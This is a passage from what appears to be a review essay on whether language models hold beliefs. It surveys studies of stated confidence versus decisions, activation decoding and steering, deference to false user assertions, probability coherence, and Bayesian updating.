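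The confidence measures are a more likely source of the problem. Pal and colleagues used three: the probability of the token for "true", the share of repeated answers that agreed, and a number stated in words. These differed considerably in how well they matched the models' actions. Yet the bets were quite stable, agreeing in direction about 90% of the time between two different betting goals. Pal and colleagues suggest that the measures may miss the confidence a model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed confidence. The stable bets are some evidence for the first explanation, but they are not conclusive, because a model that always bet on "no" would also be perfectly consistent.

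Habits of this kind seem to matter. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100 points and the questions came from a very hard exam that they mostly failed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

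The models' stated confidence could still have improved their scores. When the researchers automatically applied the right rule to it, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hard exam, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both this study and Smolin and Wilder's. On the hard exam with large penalties, only 18% of its choices were consistent with its stated confidence. Two differences between the tasks may explain why such failures were less evident in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. First, screening a patient and not screening him are both ordinary answers, whereas declining to answer goes against a strong tendency of trained models. Second, none of Smolin and Wilder's thresholds was above one third, so their prompts tested whether a model would act on a modest probability, but not whether it would hold back until it was almost certain.

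Training can make a model's decisions more consistent with the probabilities it states. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability without mentioning stakes, then added different costs. In one case, a student has failed every course so far. Supporting a student who would have stayed costs 100, and not supporting one who drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The models often made decisions that conflicted with their stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when costs were added.

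The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities and the decisions they implied. This made the models substantially more consistent, including on subjects and wordings left out of the training. Some of the gap between what the models state and how they act therefore comes from a lack of skill in working out what a probability implies.

The changed probabilities are a stronger reason to doubt that these reports are beliefs, because the stakes are not evidence about whether a student will drop out. An attitude that changes with the stakes is more like a working assumption, as when the hiker packs as though the hut were closed.

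### A degree of belief or a risk score

A hospital risk calculator adds up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure and converts the total into a probability. Given 16 suitable rules, one for each prompt, it would pass Smolin and Wilder's kidney test perfectly, but few people would conclude that it believed anything about the patient. In *do LLMs have beliefs*, an essay introducing this line of research, Wilder agrees that being predictable is not enough and adds that the predictions have to work by treating the system as a roughly rational agent. The calculator also meets that condition on a task this narrow.

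In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. A weighted sum of the differences between the two options' ratings predicted 80.4% of the choices in new pairs. The attribute the models named as mattering most matched the one with the greatest weight in that choice only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning a stable pattern of priorities that the models can only partly report.

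The kidney profiles are also lists of attributes, so a weighted sum might explain much of what the models did with them. The Werewolf results would be harder to explain this way, because a model has to process the conversation and identify who is accusing whom and why before it can add up points for suspicious behavior. If *z* is a score, at least in that domain it depends on a good deal of interpretation. It could represent the probability that Jamie is a werewolf, or just how suspicious Jamie sounds.

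New experiments could separate these possibilities. One could add a frightening but irrelevant illness to a patient's profile. A score for how alarming the profile sounds would rise, but a degree of belief about kidney disease should stay the same. One could also ask which painkiller to give the patient, without mentioning his kidneys. Some common painkillers are risky for people with kidney disease, so a model that believed he probably had it should avoid recommending them. All 16 prompts in the original experiment asked about the event itself or a decision explicitly tied to it, so they barely tested whether *z* was connected to anything else.

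The prompts also all contained the same profile. Sixteen separate mechanisms that each responded appropriately to it would produce answers that rose and fell together, even if the model had no common state behind them. The branching experiment partly addresses this problem, because its answers still varied together from run to run although the profile stayed the same. But the written passages could explain that shared variation, so only evidence from inside the models could show whether a shared state produces the answers.

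Whether *z* counts as a belief depends largely on how widely the model uses it. The hiker uses the belief about boiling water for many purposes, while the hospital calculator uses its number for only one. Smolin and Wilder showed that strong models' decisions fit one number across different wordings, payoffs and subjects. This puts the models somewhere between the calculator and the hiker, though the range of questions tested was closer to the calculator's.

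### Decisions made one at a time

Each prompt in these experiments told the model which event mattered, what its options were and often what was at stake. In ordinary life, believers have to notice for themselves that a belief is relevant, as with the potatoes at the high camp. Success on these prompts is only weak evidence that a model would notice this without being told.

Testing decisions one at a time can also miss patterns that appear over time. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones. When told to choose between two actions with equal probability, five of the models came close to the right overall share, between 49% and 55%. But they switched actions on 80–99% of consecutive choices, while independent random choices would switch about half the time. An agent that reviews a patient every week could make a similar mistake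 by skipping a test because it ordered one last week, even though the risk has not changed.

Confidence can also drift during a long task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several frontier models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through multi-step tasks. The probability an agent states at the start may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do an hour later. Researchers could measure this by stopping an agent at intervals, inferring *z* from a copy of the conversation, and checking whether *z* predicts the agent's next action.

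## Paris or New York: competing answers inside a model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers alone. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examined activations while models were still working toward an answer. Suppose a model knows that the capital of France is Paris but reads that an encyclopedia gives it as New York. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations encoded each city as it reasoned, whether this depended on the source, and whether it affected the answer. They originally set out to test one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to act on beliefs and to update them by monitoring its own states.

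They define a belief as an internal representation that arises in response to a prompt and guides the response. The model need not take it to be true, so Paris and New York can both be "beliefs" at once. This definition is much weaker than the everyday idea of belief and is closest to the standard of use.

### Turning activations into words

To find out what an activation encodes, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the model put it into words, using a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). They record the activations for one token at one layer while the model reasons about France. Then they start a separate run, in which a user writes "Tell me about something" and the reply begins "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They replace the activations for "x" with the recorded ones and let the model continue. If it describes Paris, the recorded activations count as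 encoding Paris.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow a model as it processed the last word of "Alexander the Great". At successive layers, the decoded text was about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B to think freely before giving a final answer. They decoded the activations for every token of this reasoning in about a quarter of the layers, where the signal was strongest. The dominance of an answer *b* is the share of these token-layer pairs that encode it:

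dominance(b) = (number of token-layer pairs that encode b) / (tokens × layers)

They left out tokens where no layer encoded either answer. Here is an invented example with five tokens and four layers.

| Token | Layers encoding Paris | Layers encoding New York |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| claim | 0 | 3 |
| but | 2 | 1 |
| capital | 4 | 0 |
| is | 2 | 0 |

Excluding "The" leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Paris has a dominance of 8/16 = 0.5 and New York has a dominance of 4/16 = 0.25, so the difference is 0.25. The difference would be 1 if every pair encoded only Paris, and −1 if every pair encoded only New York.

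### Britannica, Reddit and a bare assertion

The experimenters drew questions from a large set of simple facts and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when nothing contradicted it. They ran 300 questions in each condition. The table shows their prompts, adapted to the French example, and the median difference in dominance.

| Condition | What the model reads | Gemma | Llama |
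|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Doubt | Its memory for facts is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Neutral mention | New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Unreliable source | An anonymous Reddit post says the capital is New York | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Bare assertion | The capital is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Reliable source | *Encyclopedia Britannica* says the capital is New York | −0.40 | 0.20 |
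| Trust itself | The bare assertion, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Trust the user | The bare assertion, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning New York had a small effect, while asserting that it was the capital had a large one. Compared with the neutral mention, the assertion lowered the score by 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama. On this measure, the assertion typically led Gemma, but not Llama, to favor the false answer.

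The models responded mainly to the assertion itself and only slightly to its source. Replacing Reddit with *Britannica* lowered the score by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama, and in both models *Britannica* had little more effect than the bare assertion. The change was in the right direction for a system that responds to evidence, but these results don't establish how large it should have been. In Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the source made a difference of 0.04.

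The scores were also typically positive when a model gave its original answer and negative when it gave the false one, and they predicted the final answer in 90% of cases.

### Bees and flowers

In the factual task, one answer comes from the model's memory and the other from the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also used a task in which both answers come from the same sentence, so neither has the advantage of being the only one in the prompt. In "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", for example, the model has to decide whether "it" refers to the bee or the flower.

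The pattern was the same but much weaker. Without any manipulation, the median score was 0.18 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama. Changing the source of the sentence from a reliable one (a teacher writing it on the board) to an unreliable one (a satirical column) lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.10 in Gemma and from 0.11 to 0.08 in Llama. Instructing the models to choose the implausible reading brought both models' scores to about zero.

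These small differences may partly reflect a problem with the measure. In a sentence about a bee landing on a flower, the activations for "flower" plausibly also carry information about the bee, so the two answers are harder to separate than Paris and New York.

### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To test whether dominance affects the answer, the experimenters took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, from a token where no layer encoded the chosen one. They then added these activations, *h′*, to the model's own, *h*, at every tenth token of its reasoning:

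new h = (h + αh′) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖

The number α sets the strength of the push, and the fraction restores the activations to their original overall size. This experiment pushes activations toward a particular answer, whereas earlier ones pushed them along a general truth direction.

The push counted as a success if it moved the gap between the two answers' scores at the final step in the intended direction, whether or not the answer changed. This would happen half the time by chance. On the factual questions, the success rate ranged from 66.7% for pushing Gemma toward the original answer to 85.4% for pushing it toward the false one. For pronouns, it was 67.3–82.6%. A slightly stronger push changed the final answer in 28% of cases.

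The controls make it fairly clear that the content of the added activations mattered. In Llama's factual task, the push succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 53% for random noise of the same size and 42% for activations unrelated to either answer. Noise changed only 4.6% of final answers, and the unrelated activations changed 6.5%.

The push could also have worked indirectly, by making the model write different reasoning and then follow it. But when the experimenters forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word, 19% of the answers still changed, so at least some of the influence passed through the activations. Smolin and Wilder's experiment left open whether consistent answers rely only on a verdict in the written text, and this result addresses that doubt.

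### A claim accepted or a word in mind

The decoded text is about Paris or New York, not about the claim that either city is the capital of France. Only the claim can be believed or denied. A person explaining why New York is not the capital would also be thinking about New York.

This happens in the models too. In 64% of the cases where they resisted the false claim and gave their original answer, their activations still strongly encoded the false answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this because they meant to measure how strongly a concept is encoded, not whether the model endorses it. They also report that only 0.23% of nearly 10 million decoded texts negated an answer. This is not very reassuring, because the decoding prompt asks for a description. Activations from a sentence rejecting New York could easily produce an ordinary description of New York, which would be counted as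 support for New York.

The neutral mention, "New York is a city", shows that the measure responds to more than the presence of a word in the prompt. The measure also does more than count words in the model's reasoning, since such a count predicted the final answer only 72.8% of the time. But the neutral mention gives the model no reason to consider New York as an answer, while a false assertion does, whether the model accepts or rejects it. "The capital of France is not New York" would be a better control. If it raised New York's dominance as much as the assertion did, the measure would be detecting attention to a candidate answer. A much smaller increase would strengthen the case for acceptance.

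The decoding run can also add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Activations that encode only France might lead the model to write that France is a European country whose capital is Paris, and the activations would then be counted as encoding Paris. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They taught one model facts about invented people and used it to decode the activations of another model that had never learned them. The decoded text gave the right facts 24–50% of the time, depending on the type of fact, so those facts must have come from the decoding model.

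Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the same model for both jobs, so any added knowledge at least came from that model. The error would also favor Paris in every condition, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves. For example, Llama's positive score after the bare assertion may partly come from decodings of "France".

The steering results are similarly ambiguous. Adding activations for New York may make the model more inclined to accept that New York is the capital of France, or just more inclined to say "New York". One could add the same activations while the model answers a question about the capital of Italy. If "New York" became just as likely there, the effect would not be specific to France. One could also ask the steered model which river runs through the French capital, since a model that had accepted the claim should name the Hudson.

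The measure therefore seems to detect which answers are active in a model's reasoning, and the steering shows that this activity influences the response. The model uses these answers, but that doesn't establish that it believes them, since a person weighing two answers has both in mind before believing either.

### Told to trust the user

Instructions about whom to trust had a larger effect than the quality of the source. Gemma's score was 0.48 lower when the instruction favored the user than when it favored the model's own knowledge, and Llama's was 0.14 lower. An order to treat the user as authoritative, whatever the model knows, is not evidence about France. If the score measured what the model takes to be true, *Britannica* should affect it more than an order does. The score seems to measure something more like a working assumption, or what Bratman calls acceptance.

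*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) offers a plausible account of what such an instruction does. In the study, models received the statement "The capital of France is London" with an instruction either to ignore it or to rely only on it. In models fine-tuned to do this well, a single direction in one layer determined whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt. The same direction worked in versions without this fine-tuning. An instruction to defer may therefore change which answer a model uses without changing its stored knowledge that Paris is the capital.

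Some of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' own results fit this account. When told to trust the user, Llama gave the false answer even when that answer was less dominant, and the original more dominant, than in the other conditions where it answered falsely. In another experiment, they took cases where the model had given its original answer and made both answers more active at once. The model's answer changed 10.3% of the time if the instruction favored the user, but only 1.4% of the time if it favored the model's own knowledge. The instruction seems to act partly as a rule for choosing between the two answers.

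A truth probe might not reveal whether the model had changed its mind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told the same version of Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Their probe for factual answers then rated false answers above true ones. Gemma is unlikely to have changed its mind about whether sound travels through a vacuum, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such shifts reflect a role the model is playing. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth.

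A more direct test would be to withdraw the instruction. After the model has answered "New York", the experimenter could say that the user no longer has any special authority and ask where the French president lives. The model should return to "Paris" if it was only deferring to the user, but still answer "New York" if its belief had changed.

### Asking models for their own scores

None of the six standards requires a believer to report its own states. A dog can expect food without being able to report that it does. But if models could report their states reliably, researchers would have another way to check their measurements. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report how dominant an answer was.

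They adapted a method from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, based on experiments in which people see a score computed from their brain activity. Each model read 30 questions labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been, with no explanation of the labels, and then had to label new questions. On factual questions, the two models were right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On pronouns, Gemma was right 39–43% of the time, while Llama did no better than chance.

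The models may have worked out the labels from the wording. A question that never mentions New York will usually have a low score for New York, and anyone could learn that from the examples. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that a test of self-knowledge must therefore concern something an outside observer couldn't recover from the text. They cite a model that seemed able to report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but reported a high one whenever it had been asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was.

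Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues checked for this by using different types of prompt for the examples and the test questions. Accuracy fell only from 47% to 45%, but different types of prompt can still share clues, such as whether they contain a false claim. They then added activations for the false answer without changing the text. Gemma's "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47% on factual questions. Across both models, the average label moved 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the added activations encoded something unrelated.

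This is good evidence that the labels depend on more than the wording. It is weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because the added activations change what the model is processing, much as an extra mention of New York would. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that the model could derive the label from this content without separately monitoring its own states.

In a stricter experiment, Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations, which is harder than reporting them. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. Any effects were small and varied between models and types of sentence. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also found only limited control.

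## Whether stated probabilities cohere and follow the evidence

Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probabilities agree well with its decisions. Those probabilities could still conflict with one another, or change in the wrong way when the model reads something new. Philosophers who work with degrees of belief usually require them to obey the axioms of probability at any one time, and to change by a rule called conditioning when new evidence arrives.

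Under the axioms of probability, no probability is below 0, a claim that is certain to be true gets 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

### A bet that loses whatever happens

Suppose a hiker gives a 60% chance that the hut is open and a 50% chance that it is closed. By her own estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the hut is open, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it is closed. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $1.10 and has to pay out exactly $1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the general formula for the bettor's winnings:

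total payoff = Σ sⱼ(1ⱼ − qⱼ)

Here *qⱼ* is the probability she gives to a claim, *sⱼ* is the number of tickets she buys on it (negative if she sells), and 1ⱼ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the hut is open, the hiker gets (1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.5) = −0.1 dollars. If it is closed, she gets (0 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.5), which is also −0.1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money either way a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities violate the axioms. A language model has no money to lose, but probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would still be inconsistent, because together they value a certain dollar at $1.10.

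Conditioning can be worked out for the same hut. Suppose the hiker now gives a 30% chance that it is open, and thinks she would have an 80% chance of seeing smoke if it were open and a 20% chance if it were closed. Then she sees smoke. Her new probability should be

P(open | smoke) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

She could go wrong in several ways. If she moved to 0.2, the direction of the change would be wrong. If she moved to 0.95, the direction would be right and the size wrong. And if she moved to 0.63 but still gave 0.7 to the hut being closed, her new probabilities would be incoherent. (If she changed her mind only because a friend kept contradicting her, she would have no evidence to condition on.)

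### Coherence in one chat and across many

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two GPT models and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked for each probability in a separate prompt and then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

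Sums with more plus signs than minus signs deviated from zero, as they do with people's answers. Larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the answers may distort coherent probabilities underneath. In a model of human judgment that they apply to language models, a person draws *N* mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior expectation of strength β, which pulls every answer toward one half:

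average answer = θ·N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

Here θ is the underlying probability. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 fit the identity, but the answers would be 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum would be 0.10 instead of 0. Incoherent answers are therefore weaker evidence of incoherent beliefs than they seem. However, a system that answered 0.5 to every question would produce deviations of the same kind, so this pattern doesn't show that the underlying probabilities are coherent either.

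How experimenters read a model's probabilities also affects how well they cohere. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B's totals differed from 1 by 0.29 on average when the probabilities were read from the first token of the answer, but by only 0.12 when the model stated them as numbers. Judged by the first token, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.06, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. If Jev bought a $1 bet on each label at those prices, it would pay $1.14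 on average and get back $1.

Stronger models give much more coherent probabilities, at least when the prompt contains the relevant information. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models follow the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. The report then has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% chance of being true. Potash gave each model relevant records, such as the source's past reports, and asked for each probability in a separate call so that the model couldn't see its other answers. The model's direct estimate of the total probability differed from the total calculated from its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was several times larger for Claude Haiku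 5.5, the least coherent of the seven.

Some of these gaps could come from a model answering the same question differently each time. To separate this noise from real conflict, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near one half. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and correcting for noise left a gap of 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's, so only Gemini's gaps are good evidence that a model's judgments conflict.

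Forecasts about the real world are harder to keep coherent, because the prompt doesn't contain the numbers needed to calculate them. Filbry and colleagues gave three models 30 sets of related forecasting questions, such as whether a *Spider-Man* film would score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes. Under the three rules they tested, an event's probability should stay the same when the question describes it differently, fit with the probabilities of the alternatives, and not exceed the probability of a broader event that includes it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced probabilities that, used as betting odds, could guarantee a loss in more than half of the sets. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

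Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across chats. The conclusion about the rules is well supported. Success within a chat is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that can see it has just answered 60% can get 40% for the opposite by subtraction. The failure across chats may also be less serious than it looks, because even a small discrepancy, such as answers of 60% and 41%, allows a sure loss. A better test of beliefs held within a conversation would be to copy the conversation at one point and ask each question in a separate copy. The model would have the same context each time but could not adjust one answer to fit another.

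A model's probabilities can also change without new evidence. Conditioning requires the average of the hiker's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, to equal her present one. Before she looks for smoke, she has a 38% chance of moving up to 0.63 and a 62% chance of moving down to about 0.10, so the average is still 0.30. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. On average, its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift violates the requirement because the model's own answers gave it no new evidence about the question.

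### The same forecast on different evidence

A single probability doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and an observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with *k* heads in *n* tosses is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Conditioning weights each value of θ by this probability, and the average of the weighted values is the forecast for the next toss:

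P(heads next) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

It is as if the observer had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. The table compares two observers who have seen the same share of heads in different numbers of tosses.

| | 6 heads in 8 tosses | 48 heads in 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 7/10 = 0.70 | 49/66 ≈ 0.74 |
| Forecast after 16 more tosses with 4 heads | 11/26 ≈ 0.42 | 53/82 ≈ 0.65 |

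The two observers give similar answers now, but only one should stop expecting heads after the new tosses. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current forecast, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. An ideal observer's belief has a weight of 8 in the left column and 64 in the right.

To measure weight in language models, the researchers varied the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in *m* new tosses, κ, and fitted the resulting forecasts to a line:

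new forecast = c + aπ + Sκ  weight = m·a/S

The number *a* measures how much the old evidence still counts, and *S* how much the new tosses count. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82. Since *a* is four times *S*, the weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

The experiment tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. A model read the old tosses either as a full record, with one letter for each toss, or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. It then read 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads. Without writing out any reasoning, it gave either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. An ideal observer would treat the record and the summary as the same evidence and give matching answers to both questions. The table shows how much weight five of the models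 gave to 64 tosses.

| Model | Next hundred: record | Next hundred: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Across the nine models, a record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and a summary 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Matching forecasts could still reflect different beliefs. For the six models they ran on their own computers, the researchers picked cases where the record and the summary led to nearly the same forecast, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of these models, the forecast from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the forecast from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the forecast from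 the record moved 2.5 times as far as the forecast from the summary.

Layout also affected the models' predictions of the next outcome, which responded to 16 new tosses on a separate line but barely to the same tosses at the end of the old record's line. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence and re-estimate the answer from the text each time. This would explain why new tosses largely erased a forecast that the researchers had installed in two models with 8 billion weights by changing the activations, with no tosses in the text to support it. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the installed difference remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with more than 40% for a forecast based on a real record. An equally long passage about a town library left the installed forecast in place.

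When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether they saw a summary or the full record. Most models in current use reason before they answer, so the failure may be less common in practice than the table suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, although GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55–73% of the weight of the record. But a coin is the easiest case because its evidence can be counted, unlike the evidence about a patient's kidneys or the werewolf in a game. The single number in Smolin and Wilder's experiments may predict a model's present decisions well without showing how firmly the model holds the belief.

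### Updating by a model's own lights

When there are no coin flips to count, researchers can compare a model's update with the one its own earlier answers imply, as in the example of the hiker and the smoke. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two, which they call the information processing gap. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, the researchers ask a model how probable each of four hypotheses is and how probable the evidence would be under each. They then multiply the two answers for each hypothesis and compare the results with the probabilities the model gives after seeing the evidence.

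Some ways of presenting evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often worked better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' stated assumptions were wrong, so exact reasoning from them gave worse answers. The gap between a model's updates and Bayes' rule measures consistency, not accuracy. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes this point about the theory behind such measures, where any departure from the prior and the likelihood is a loss of information, whether or not it leads further from the truth. A model with a large gap may be drawing on knowledge that its stated probabilities leave out.

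To avoid wrong assumptions, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and gave the models every relevant probability. In one example, a measurement made the correct probabilities 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357, moving in the right direction but not far enough. With reasoning, it got both numbers exactly right. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it could not have run, and assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could write and run code, it answered 27%.

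### Sixteen results about a gene

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how models update their probabilities on evidence from real research. They built 96,000 hypotheses from published data, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true. A model gave a probability for a hypothesis, then read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave a new probability after each one.

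On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting results, and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The sizes of these changes were much less accurate. Igoe and colleagues compared how far a model's odds moved with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after such a move. Their measure is 1 if the sizes are right and lower if the model overreacts. Qwen3-30B scored 0.13 when answering without reasoning, so its changes in log-odds were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better but still overreacted. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities raised Qwen3's score to 0.89.

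They also rearranged and combined the evidence. The order in which a model reads a fixed set of results should make no difference, but some models gave more weight to what they read first. Reasoning in writing reduced this effect. When a model reads one supporting and one refuting result, the total change in log-odds should equal the sum of the changes each causes alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed this sum by 7.54 decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so its odds were off by a factor of almost six. Training reduced the error to less than 1 deciban in two versions of the model. A third version made the most accurate forecasts of all, but it still missed by 4.16 decibans and had the strongest bias toward early evidence among the trained versions.

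An effect of order is a plain inconsistency, because the order of the results carried no information. The rule about sums holds only if the two results are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed. Experiments on related drugs may overlap, so a consistent model could depart from the rule to some extent. The overreaction measure compares a model with the world, so a consistent model could fail it by overestimating how much one cell line reveals about another. Igoe and colleagues use "weight of evidence" to mean the size of a change in log-odds. This is almost the reverse of weight in the coin study, where a belief with more weight changes less.

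The overreaction seems to be real. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found that reasoning models infer more from new data than a rational agent would. Their choices agreed with their stated beliefs, so they weren't just overstating those beliefs. The coin study suggests that models overreact with records too. If a model treats 64 old tosses as though they were 25, it gives the new ones too much weight.

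The clearest improvement in stronger models is in the coherence of probabilities stated at one time. Zhu and Griffiths saw this in their larger models, and Potash found near-perfect agreement. Even weak models mostly updated in the right direction. The size of updates depends more on how a model answers than on how big it is, and comes closer to the correct amount with written reasoning, code and training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models follow the theorem more closely, but its measure tracks whether larger changes occur where the theorem calls for them. That measure can improve even while every change remains too large.

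### Bad updating or no belief

People often break the rules of probability. A hiker whose probabilities add up to 1.1 has made a mistake, but we would still say she has beliefs about the hut. Yamin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models, arguing that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. On this view, the probability axioms and the rule of conditioning are standards of rationality, and a model that fails to meet them has beliefs but reasons poorly.

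This works well when a model misjudges only the strength of evidence. If it treats a result as eight times stronger than it is, it still has a state that rises with evidence for a claim and falls with evidence against it. This works less well when a model rejects both a statement and its negation, or gives the same 64 tosses a weight of 9 or 25 depending on the question, because it is then hard to say which degree of belief the model has. Interpretationists, who attribute beliefs because they make behavior predictable, have to count this as evidence against belief. A representationalist could hold that the model has one stored state and reads it badly, but would need evidence from the activations.

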